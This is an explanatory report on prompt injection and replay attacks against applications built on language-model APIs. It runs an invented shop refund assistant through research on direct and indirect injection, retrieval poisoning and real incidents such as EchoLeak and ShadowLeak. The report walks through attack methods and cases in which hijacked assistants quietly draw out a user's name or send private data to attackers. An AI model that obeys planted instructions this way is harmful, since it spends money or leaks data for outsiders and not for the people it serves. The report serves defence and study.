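# Prompt injection and replay attacks on applications built on language-model APIs

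## How an application on a language-model API is put together

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Most companies that use one send text over the internet to a provider that runs the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and get text back. They do this through the provider's application programming interface (API), and write ordinary software around that exchange, such as a support desk or a coding tool.

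Such software faces two attacks that have little in common technically. In prompt injection, text that the model should treat as data, such as the body of an email, changes the model's behavior as an instruction would. In a replay attack, someone captures a valid message between two computers and resends it, and the receiver accepts it again. Prompt injection is specific to language models and got its name in 2022. Replay is much older and works against any system that does not check for repeats. Both are risks for an application that can spend money.

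This report uses an invented shop's support assistant, built from standard parts, as its example throughout. The assistant reads customers' emails and the shop's order documents, drafts replies, and can ask another company's payment service to refund a customer. The shop owes $40 to a customer who wrote in about a lamp that arrived broken. The payment service pays out only on a signed request, which carries a value computed from the request's contents and a secret key.

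### From the email to the refund request

A staff member opens the customer's email and asks the assistant to deal with it. The application's code then puts together a prompt to send to the model. It starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the application sends with each request. The shop's system prompt sets out the returns policy and the tone of replies. The code then adds the user message, which here is the staff member's request, followed by the email itself. Finally, it searches the store of order documents and adds the best matches, a step known as retrieval. The finished prompt contains text from the developer, the staff member, the customer and whoever filled in the order documents, which might include a supplier or a courier.

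The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that it processes as numbers. Developers do not usually see this sequence. They supply a list of messages, each labelled with a role such as "system" or "user", and a formatting step joins the messages into that sequence. According to documentation from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, this step adds special control tokens to mark where one speaker's part stops and another's starts. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two models covered in the documentation, use different control tokens, and either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. The boundary between the developer's words and everyone else's is therefore a few tokens in the sequence, which the model has learned to interpret.

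Role names vary between systems. OpenAI's format for its open gpt-oss models has five roles, and what most people call the system prompt goes into a "developer" message. The application assigns each message's role, and the label does not show who wrote the text. OpenAI (2024) described the "user" role as holding either input from end users or, as a catch-all, data for the model to work on. If the shop's developer pastes the customer's email in under "user", the email gets the same label as the staff member's request, and a model can mistake an instruction in the email for one it should follow.

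So far the assistant can only write. To act, it needs tools. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, sets out the exchange in five steps:

1. The application sends the prompt together with a list of functions that the model may call.
2. The model returns a tool call, which is structured output with the name of a function and the arguments to run it with.
3. The application's own code runs the function.
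4. The application sends the result back to the model.
5. The model returns a final answer, or further tool calls.

In one of the guide's examples, a tool issues refunds for lost orders. According to the guide, the provider inserts the function definitions into the system message, so they too reach the model as text in the sequence.

Step 3 matters most for security. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model has no connection to the payment service and never holds the signing key. It produces a short piece of data that amounts to "refund, order 1182, $40", and the shop's code turns that into a signed request. Anything the code doesn't check at this point goes unchecked. OpenAI recommends a strict mode that forces each tool call to fit the declared format. This guarantees that the call has the right fields with the right types of value, but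 it doesn't check whether the shop owes anyone the money.

Developers can also decide how much of the request the model writes. OpenAI advises against having the model fill in arguments that the code already has. If the order number is known from an earlier step, the refund function should take no arguments and the code should supply the number. OpenAI presents this as a way to reduce the model's work. It also prevents text in the prompt from changing which order is refunded, though OpenAI does not discuss this effect. The text can still affect whether the refund happens.

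Most tasks take several rounds. For the broken lamp, the model might call a function that looks up the order, then the refund function, then one that sends a reply to the customer. Anthropic describes the code for this as a loop that runs the tools, returns the results, and repeats as long as the model's response ends in a tool call. An application in which the model chooses a series of tool calls to finish a task is an agent.

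Each new request includes the earlier messages along with the latest result, so the model still receives the customer's email from the first round when it decides on the refund in the second. Tool results are also added to the sequence, and they can contain text from anywhere. With some tools, the application does not see that text before the model does. Anthropic runs web search and web-page fetching on its own servers, and ordinarily feeds the results to the model before the application receives any response. If the shop's assistant looked up a courier's tracking page this way, the shop's code could not inspect the page before the model read it.

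### What the payment service can check

The shop then sends the refund request to the payment service. The request contains an order number, an amount and some evidence of where the message came from. This evidence can take several forms. The payment service has no access to the email, the system prompt or the model.

The simplest is a bearer key, a secret that the sender includes with each request. Calls to model APIs commonly use one. For example, the sample call in OpenAI's *Webhooks* carries the developer's key in a header, a labelled line at the top of the request. In *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, an internet standard for such keys, Jones and Hardt (2012) call them bearer tokens and define them by the fact that anyone who has one can use it in any way that any other holder can. A bearer key therefore shows little more than that the sender has it. It does not show which holder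 sent the request, and it is not tied to the contents, since the same key would accompany a refund of $40 or $4,000. A thief who copies the key can make new requests with it and has no need to replay old ones. Jones and Hardt therefore require encryption in transit, and they advise against putting the key in a web address, which servers are likely to log.

A hash function ties the evidence to the contents by turning a message into a short value of fixed length, called a hash or digest. With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest is 256 bits long whether the message is one line or a whole book. NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls its approved hash functions secure because nobody can feasibly work back from a digest to a message that fits it, or find two messages with the same digest. Any change to the message will almost certainly change the digest. A hash on its own is good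 for detecting accidental changes, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can alter both the message and the digest. Anyone can do the calculation, so someone who changed $40 to $400 could compute a new digest and attach it.

A keyed hash closes this gap by mixing in a secret. The standard method is HMAC, which Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, designed for two parties who share a key. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft US standard, write it as:

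T = H( (K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M ) )

Here M is the message, H is the hash function, and K₀ is the secret key, adjusted to the hash function's block length (512 bits for SHA-256). The symbol ‖ joins two strings end to end, and ⊕ combines them bit by bit, giving 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. ipad and opad are fixed, public constants. The shop's code combines the key with ipad, puts the result in front of the message and hashes the whole. It then combines the key with opad, puts that in front of the first digest and hashes again to get T, the tag sent with the request.

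The payment service holds the same key, so it repeats the calculation on the message it received and compares the tags. If anyone has changed the amount, the tags will not match. According to Sönmez Turan and Brandão, a match means that someone who knows the key made the tag for this particular message. Since the shop and the payment service both know the key, neither could use the tag to prove to a third party that the other had made it. The same key and message always give the same T, so a valid tag does not show that the request is new. To show that, the message has to include something that varies, such as a timestamp or a nonce (a value used only once).

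Public-key signatures remove the need for a shared secret. The signer has two linked keys, a private one that makes signatures and a public one that checks them. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), anyone can verify a signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. A signature can therefore serve as evidence to a third party, which an HMAC tag cannot. The difference matters when a shop, a customer and a bank later disagree about who authorised a payment. (Developers tend to speak of "signing" a request in both cases. The shop in the example uses HMAC.)

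The guarantee holds only if the private key stays private and the verifier has some independent reason to believe that the public key belongs to the person named. Without that reason, NIST points out, anybody with a working pair of keys could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. A valid signature also doesn't show when the signer sent the message, or how many times. The standard leaves timeliness to a separate guideline.

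All of these requests normally travel inside TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption used for web addresses that begin with "https". *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla), the current standard, lists the properties a connection should have even if an attacker controls the entire network. The server proves its identity to the client. Only the two endpoints can read the data, although an observer can still see roughly how much data is sent. Nobody can modify the data in transit without being detected. Proof of the client's identity is optional, which is one reason services also ask for a bearer key or a signature.

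TLS protects data only while it travels over the connection. Once the refund request reaches the payment service, it is readable again, and a copy may end up in a log or pass through other software. Anyone who can read that copy has the complete request, including the tag. TLS also doesn't check whether a message is misleading, so it protects an email written to mislead the assistant just as it protects the honest complaint about the lamp.

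### Two ways to lose $40

Suppose first that there was no broken lamp. An email reaches the shop with text in it that leads the model to return a refund call for $40. The shop's code handles this call like any other: it builds the request, computes a new HMAC tag and sends everything over TLS. At the payment service, the tag matches, the contents are intact and the request has never come in before, so the service pays. Nobody should have approved the refund, but every cryptographic check gave the correct result, because the shop's own software did make the request. The failure happened earlier, and checking who wrote the text the model was acting on would have exposed it.

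Now suppose that the lamp was broken, the shop's request was right, and the payment service has paid the $40. Someone with a copy of that request then sends it again, unchanged. The tag still matches, which shows that the request is authentic but not that it is new. Unless the service checks whether it has already accepted this request, it pays another $40 on a refund that the customer was entitled to only once. The attacker doesn't need to break the HMAC, learn the key or interact with the model.

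The payment service can answer the second question from its own records, provided the request contains something that distinguishes it from a repeat. It cannot answer the first, because the shop sends it an order number and an amount but not the email that led to the request.

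## Why a model obeys instructions hidden in data

The false refund began with an email that changed what the model did. Riley Goodside showed the same weakness in a much simpler setting on September 11, 2022, using GPT-3, an OpenAI model that developers were already building products on. Goodside's prompt told the model to translate a text from English into French. The text was an order to drop the translation and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It still did so after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must carry on translating.

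The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack prompt injection and explained why it mattered. Developers built products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions to whatever the user typed, so any user could supply instructions too. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Strangers soon got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten to overthrow the president unless he supported remote work.

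All of these were direct injection, in which the attacker types into the application. That November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, measured how well it worked. They tried two kinds of attack on 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications. Goal hijacking makes the model print a phrase the attacker chose, and prompt leaking makes it print the developer's prompt. The best goal-hijacking attack succeeded 58.6% of the time and the best prompt-leaking attack 23.6%, and neither took special skill to write. Goal hijacking worked far better on the most capable GPT-3 model they tried than on the smallest, where it succeeded 13.8% of the time, plausibly because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following the attacker's.

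### Injection and jailbreaking

People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, or getting a model to break its own safety rules, for example by explaining how to make a weapon. Willison (2024) objected to this usage. In his definitions, reproduced in the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection attacks an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, and it can't occur unless the two are joined. The shop's case fits this definition of prompt injection, since refunding $40 is a normal part of the assistant's job that no safety rule forbids, and the refund is wrong only because of who asked for it.

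An experiment in *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) supports the distinction. Deleting the rule that told GPT-4o to protect a secret raised the injections' success rate only from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is within the margin of error, so the attacks had not been working by defeating that rule.

Not everyone uses the terms this way, though. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 top ten for language-model applications. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, that entry also covers jailbreaking, as does the corresponding part of MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A success rate for "prompt injection" may therefore measure either attack. The two need different protection, because a model that always refuses to explain how to make a weapon could still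 follow an injected instruction to refund the wrong person.

### One sequence and no parser

Most software that accepts commands has a parser, which uses a fixed grammar to identify the commands in the input before anything runs. A language model has no such stage. It processes the control tokens that separate speakers in the same way as the rest of the sequence, and those tokens affect the output only because of what the model learned about them in training. If that training was too weak, nothing else in the model prevents it from following an instruction in an email it was given as data.

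In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked inside models to see how much the role markers matter. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles, including the model's own reasoning, and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which role's markers surrounded a token. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

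They ran this classifier on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models. With the correct markers in place, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. That average was 83% with all markers removed. With the whole conversation marked as user text, it was 85% and the probability for the user role was 2%, so the style of the writing had outweighed the label. Style also outweighed the label in several models when text that read like a user's request was labeled as tool output, as a fetched web page would be. The classifier gave that text less than a 20% probability of being tool output.

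This confusion also correlates with successful attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent give away private data, success rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. Ye and colleagues also tested the effect of style directly. One of their attacks imitated a model's reasoning style. When they had another model reword the imitation to keep the argument but drop the style, success fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. Rewording may change more than style, but such a large drop would be hard to explain if the labels determined how the model treated the text.

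### Why the database fix does not carry over

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language many applications use to send commands to a database. Suppose the shop's website looks up orders by customer name, and its code pastes whatever the visitor types into the middle of an SQL command. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the shop's command early and add another, such as one that deletes the customer table. The database runs both commands because nothing in the text it receives separates the shop's part from the visitor's.

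A parameterised query prevents this. The shop's code sends the command with a placeholder where the name belongs, and passes the name separately. The database parses only the developer's part as SQL. It compares whatever the visitor typed with the names in the table, even if the text is a valid SQL command.

Willison at first hoped for something similar in language models, an API that would take the instructions in one field and the data in another. The model behind such an API still receives one sequence, and text in the data field could hijack a GPT-3 model that already had two such fields. Within days, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". In April 2023 he added a note to his original post that the two-field solution looked extremely difficult, if not impossible,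 with the current design of language models.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went further and advised against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection at all. David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that experienced security staff assumed the two problems were alike. They would then expect a fix like the parameterised query and design their systems as if one existed. But the parameterised query works because a database already handles commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token, so methods that highlight the data or train the model to prefer instructions add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concluded that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

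The markers do leave some trace inside the model, or Ye and colleagues could not have trained their classifier. "No distinction" is therefore a little too strong if taken literally. But the trace is too weak to serve as a security boundary, so the NCSC's practical point still holds.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that a user tricks into using permissions the user lacks. The shop's customer cannot send requests to the payment service, but the assistant can. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose permission it is acting on. But David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to plan for the risk that remains. The history of SQL injection gives some reason for urgency. By David C's account, it peaked around 2010, when websites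 depended on SQL but most had not yet protected themselves, and it took about a decade of breaches to make it rare.

### Two tasks in one prompt

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave the attack a formal definition. An application has a target task, made up of an instruction sᵗ and some data xᵗ. With f standing for the model and ‖ again joining two strings, the normal response is

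f( sᵗ ‖ xᵗ )

The attacker wants the model to carry out an injected task, with its own instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ. An attack A is any method of combining these with the original data to produce compromised data:

x̃ = A( xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ )

The model then receives sᵗ ‖ x̃, and the attack succeeds if the response completes the injected task instead of the target task. The attacker can change only the data, not the instruction sᵗ or the model, and does not need to know what sᵗ contains.

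In the shop, sᵗ is the returns policy and the staff member's request to deal with an email, and xᵗ is the email and the order record. The injected instruction sᵉ is to issue a refund, and xᵉ is the order number and the amount. A is the method the attacker uses to work these into the email. The attack succeeds if f( sᵗ ‖ x̃ ) contains a refund call that f( sᵗ ‖ xᵗ ) would not contain.

This definition lets researchers measure an attack's success. Liu and colleagues scored how well a model performed the injected task when it was placed inside the data. They also computed a matching rate, which compares that response with f( sᵉ ‖ xᵉ ), the response to the injected task alone. They needed the second measure because a model that is bad at the injected task will score poorly on the first even when the attack fully succeeds. They used seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising,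 as both target and injected tasks, giving 49 combinations. Over ten models, their strongest attack had an average score of 0.62 and a matching rate of 0.78.

In the GPT-4 tests, the instruction was in the system message and the data was in the user message, as a careful developer would arrange them. The simplest attack, which only added the injected task to the end of the data, still scored 0.62.

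That result no longer reflects how current models perform. In an agent test by Ye and colleagues, ordinary injections succeeded 26% of the time on one model and at most 2% of the time on the others. Adding the imitation reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model. In terms of the formula, f has improved against the older choices of A, but attackers have found new ones.

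### When the data contains no instruction

An attacker can send an email that doesn't change the model's task but gives false information about a fact the task depends on. Neither Liu and colleagues' definition of prompt injection nor the common description, "instructions hidden in data", covers this attack, because both assume that the attacker brings a separate task.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The right response depends on whether that claim is true. To test whether existing filters could catch such claims, they wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One version asserted that the assistant already had authority to reply, and the other made a neutral request. Two versions of Prompt Guard,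 Meta's filter for injected text, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The filters were given only the emails, which don't show what the recipient has authorised.

In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon (2026) propose a definition that covers these cases. They count outside text as indirect injection (injection placed in content that the application fetches) when it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. They call the result task tampering if the agent continues its assigned job but gets part of it wrong.

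Their main example is close to the shop's. A marketplace agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user has told it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer submits evidence that gives a false reason for raising the refund to $1,074.99. If the agent pays the higher amount, it has still used the right tool, for the right customer, to finish its task. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave, the buyer would have the authority to answer, so a lie about the damage would be misinformation and not injection.

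Zhang and colleagues built 90 such cases in a simulated office, software project and marketplace. Two people independently checked each draft case against the definition, and the team revised or discarded the ones that failed. Within a case, the task, the attacker and the harmful result stayed fixed while the planted text varied. The text could misstate any of six things the agent relies on: its goal, the rule for deciding, the actions available, the consequences of an action, the meaning of something it has observed, or the current situation. This produced 1,343 attacks that each misstated one of these things, plus one attack per case that combined several. The team ran them all on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM-5.

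Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average, from 11.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% on DeepSeek V3.1. The table gives the average for each type of attack, without a defence and with one that tries to detect and remove injected text before the agent reads it.

| What the planted text misstates | No defence | Detection and removal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's goal | 15.0% | 2.4% |
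| The rule for deciding | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The actions available | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The consequences of an action | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The meaning of an observation | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current state of affairs | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The attacks in the first row are the closest to those in most earlier tests, and detection stops nearly all of them. The text in the last two rows reads like ordinary information about the case, and much of it gets through. A defence that restricts which tool calls an agent may make did little against any type, with average success of 15.4%, because the task itself required the harmful call. A security team that tested only with planted commands would overestimate its protection.

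These percentages could be higher or lower in real deployments. Every case included an instruction about which source to trust, which real users often don't give. But every case also involved a task in which the planted text mattered, while a real attacker has to guess what the agent will be working on.

### Whether training can fix it

Some researchers treat the flaw as part of the design. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) attributes it to the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, because transformers process instructions and untrusted data in the same context. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, also calls the problem architectural. It adds that the studies it reviews use different agents, attacks and measures of success, and together show a partial reduction in risk.

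Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a more general argument, which would apply to an agent of any architecture. Suppose the shop's assistant receives an email claiming that a manager has approved a refund, and it has no way to check. The claim may be true, or an attacker may have invented it. Because the assistant receives the same input in both cases, it must issue the refund with the same probability p. The attack therefore succeeds with probability p, and the assistant wrongly refuses the honest customer with probability 1 − p. Training can change p, but it cannot make both errors unlikely, because their probabilities always add up to 1.

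The proof depends on the assistant being unable to verify the approval. If the shop's code can look it up in its own records, the two situations no longer look the same and the dilemma disappears. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this. They do not prove that such pairs of situations always exist, and they say that defences are not futile. They predict that as people give agents more freedom, agents will meet more claims they cannot verify.

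Companies that sell agents have still put considerable effort into training models to resist prompt injection. When OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025, Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, said it had rewarded its model in training for ignoring malicious instructions. The long-term aim was an agent that people could trust as they would a security-conscious colleague, but Stuckey also called prompt injection an unsolved problem.

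Defences against prompt injection have often performed worse in independent tests than in the papers that introduced them. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) found several less successful than reported once they varied the tasks and adapted the attacks to the defence. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind broke 12 defences against injection and jailbreaking, most of them more than 90% of the time. The team hoped that tougher testing would help produce reliable defences, but Willison (2025), discussing the same results in his series of posts *Prompt injection*, did not expect any soon.

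The confusion that Ye and colleagues measured comes from what the model learned, so a better training method might make the label on a piece of text count for more than its style. That would help a great deal against planted commands. It would help less against tampering, because even if the model correctly identified the buyer as the writer of a sentence, it would still have to determine whether the buyer is allowed to set the amount.

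Much of the remaining disagreement is over what failure rate would be acceptable. Willison considers a 99% effective fix a failure, because attackers will look for the other 1%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so at 2% a thief would send the shop around 50 emails for each false refund. A shop that caps refunds at $40 and has someone watching for odd emails might accept that. Without a cap, the same 2% success rate could cost the shop far more than the assistant saves.

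## How retrieved documents and tool results hijack an application

An attacker who plants text on a web page or in a shared document, rather than emailing it to one target, can reach every application that fetches it without contacting any of them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and gave the first systematic account of what it could do. Until then, most people had assumed the attacker would be the person typing into the chatbot.

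The team tried it on three targets. One was a chat application they had built on OpenAI's models, with tools to search the web, fetch pages, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes. The tools returned only material the team had prepared, so no attack affected a real system. The other two were commercial products. GitHub Copilot suggested code to programmers. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. The team hid instructions for Bing Chat in the comments of web pages on their own computers, where no other user could come across them.

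Planted text made Bing Chat give wrong summaries of search results, stop using *The New York Times* as a source, and tell the user to verify an account to claim a gift card. In one session, the planted text told the chatbot to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. The chatbot answered a question about the weather, asked about the user's plans and job, learned that the user was a journalist, and later offered a link containing the user's name. The planted text had not specified any of those steps. In an application built for the study, the model read a planted email, looked up the address book and sent the text on to the contacts, spreading it like a computer worm. Code completion was harder to attack. Injections worked in small examples but lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

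Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks without measuring success rates, but they reported that their planted text often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. The models they tested are now several generations old, but two of their observations still help explain how such attacks work. Bing Chat would end the conversation when a user typed in a known jailbreak, but it accepted similar text from a web page, apparently because its filters covered only the chat. An injection also usually lasted for the rest of the conversation, as expected when an application resends the earlier messages with every request.

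### From planted text to tool call

An indirect injection has four stages, and the attacker need only take part in the first, which is to put the text somewhere the application will look. This seldom requires breaking in. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds retrieved documents to the prompt. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) notes that these documents may include product reviews, support tickets and public web pages, all of which outsiders can legitimately write. At the shop, the text could arrive in a supplier's delivery note.

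People who look at a document may not see the instructions planted in it. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, confirmed about 15,400 planted instructions on real websites. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata, and formatting tricks hid many of the rest.

In the second stage, the application fetches the text in response to an ordinary request from someone who has no connection with the attacker. When a staff member asks about lamp deliveries, the application retrieves the delivery note along with the other matches. That one document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. A filter that checks only what users type will miss the note because it comes from retrieval.

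The planted text can be short, because it can lead the model to fetch more instructions. In one of Greshake and colleagues' tests, a comment hidden in a mocked-up Wikipedia page made the model search for a keyword, and the search returned a second, longer set of instructions. An attacker who controls that second source can also change the instructions later. The team demonstrated this with a model that fetched new instructions from a simulated attacker's server each time the user asked it something.

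Third, the model has to follow the text as an instruction, which it may do even when the application has correctly labelled the text as a tool result.

The last stage is the model's output. If the output is a tool call, the application's code runs it like any other, and the shop pays a refund. If it is an answer, the attacker may rely on the user to believe a false summary or click a link. An answer can also do harm even if the user doesn't believe it, because chat windows often display images, which the browser has to request from a web address. If the model has written a customer's details into that address, the request sends them to whoever runs the server.

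### Getting a document retrieved

The shop's store might hold thousands of documents, and the model receives only the few that best match a question. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) worked out what a planted text therefore needs to have any effect. Their attacker chooses a question and a false answer, and wants the application to give that answer to anyone who asks the question. The attacker can add a few texts to the store but can't read what is already there or query the model.

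A retrieval system of the kind they studied turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Let g(Q) be the embedding of a question Q, and h(T) the embedding of a stored text T. The system scores each text by

sim( g(Q), h(T) )

where sim measures how alike two embeddings are. It then adds the k texts with the highest scores to the prompt. A planted text P has to meet two conditions:

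1. The retrieval condition: P's score must place it among the top k for the question.
2. The generation condition: when the model receives P as context, it must give the attacker's answer R. With f again standing for the model, f( Q ‖ P ) = R.

A planted text must be retrieved and must also lead the model to give the false answer, and these requirements can conflict. A copy of the question would match it almost perfectly but would give the model no answer to repeat. A passage written only to support the false answer might not resemble the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two parts, P = S ‖ I. I was a short passage asserting the false answer, which GPT-4 wrote in about two attempts on average. S was meant to get the text retrieved. For an attacker who knows nothing about the retrieval system, they used the question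 itself as S.

In the main experiment, the researchers planted five such texts for each question in a store of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, and the system retrieved five texts at a time. Over 100 questions, Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. With larger stores of 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, the rates were 99% and 91%. The table compares this design with simpler ones on the Wikipedia store.

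| What each planted text contained | Share of the retrieved texts that were planted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The question alone always met the retrieval condition but almost never met the generation condition. The false passage alone met the generation condition but often wasn't retrieved, although it succeeded every time on the 5.2-million-text store.

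The 97% figure depends heavily on the set-up. The system retrieved five texts and the attacker had planted five, so almost everything the model received on the subject came from the attacker. A follow-up, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), allowed only one planted text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks. Both designs also assume that the attacker knows what people will ask, which is more realistic for a shop, where staff regularly ask about refunds, than for an encyclopedia.

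Most of the planted texts in these experiments contained false statements and no instructions. Under Zhang and colleagues' proposed definition, they would count as injection only where the source had no authority over the matter, so much of this work studies something closer to misinformation. But a planted instruction also has to meet the retrieval condition, and attackers of a real product later found their own way to meet that condition.

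### Web pages, email, tools and memory

An agent that browses the web, instead of reading from a fixed store of documents, may open a page that nobody at the company has looked at. Its software often reduces the page to plain text first, which saves tokens but discards the markup showing that a sentence came from a comment or an invisible box. Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed planted instructions more often when they received plain text than when the page's structure was preserved.

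Email is an easy route for an attacker, since anyone who has the victim's address can send one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on Deep Research, the ChatGPT feature that browses and compiles reports, when a user has connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions directed the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox and then visit a web address containing that information. The agent ran on the provider's servers, so the request might not appear in the user's browser or in the records of the company's security software. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. The attack was a demonstration, and there was no sign of a campaign against real users.

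A tool's description can carry hostile text, just as its results can. The description is part of the prompt, so a developer who connects another company's tool lets that company write some of the prompt. Many applications connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking models to outside tools and data. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an attack that the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025 with a tool that offered a random fact of the day. The user had connected it alongside a genuine WhatsApp tool. The fact tool's description was harmless at first, but the tool later replaced it with one that changed how the agent used WhatsApp. The agent then sent the user's message history to the attacker's phone number. It did this with the WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved, so the user had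 no reason to refuse permission at that point.

Stored memory lets an injection persist after the conversation ends. Many assistants save notes about the user and add them to later prompts. If planted text gets into the notes, it can affect the model weeks later, when the original page is no longer open and no filter is checking it. Greshake and colleagues built a simple version of this in 2023. By February 2026, Microsoft (2026) was reporting a growing number of real cases motivated by advertising. Websites offered a "Summarize with AI" button that could also plant text in the assistant's memory and so affect its later recommendations.

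### Permissions on loan

Planted text can do harm only through the permissions the developer gave the application, which is why the NCSC compared the model to a "confused deputy".

How much an attacker gains therefore depends on the permissions the application has given the model, which can be broad. Radware's *ZombieAgent* notes that ChatGPT users can link Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, GitHub, Jira and Teams in a few clicks. Companies can also grant permissions unintentionally. In October 2026, researchers at Zenity Labs showed that an injection against one public agent on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for business agents, could compromise every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region. According to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), the injected agent disclosed its temporary credentials, and the platform's default settings allowed those credentials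 to read, change and delete the other agents. Narrower permissions would have contained the damage but would not have prevented the injection.

For data theft in particular, Willison has a simple test, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". An application is at risk if it combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out

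The shop's assistant has all three: it reads order documents, receives emails from strangers, and sends replies. An instruction planted in an email could make it look up another customer's address and include it in a reply to the attacker. If the assistant couldn't read the order documents, it would have nothing worth stealing. An attacker who couldn't email it would need another way to plant the instruction. If it could only show drafts to staff instead of sending them, the attacker would have no obvious way to receive the data.

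The third item is not always obvious, and developers tend to underestimate it. They think of sending email as an outward channel, but a web search is one too, because it sends the search terms to an outside service. Fetching a page, as in ShadowLeak, and displaying an image are also outward channels. The test also covers only data theft. The false refund in the shop's case requires no private data and no outward channel beyond the payment service, so an application can pass Willison's test and still lose $40.

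### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, met all three conditions in a product that thousands of businesses were already using. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the email, files and chats they have access to. Only employees can use it, but in January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending one email, and reported the flaw to Microsoft. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

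*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account of the attack. It could expose anything in the model's context, including the conversation so far, whatever Copilot had fetched from the user's mailbox, OneDrive, SharePoint sites and Teams chats, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation.

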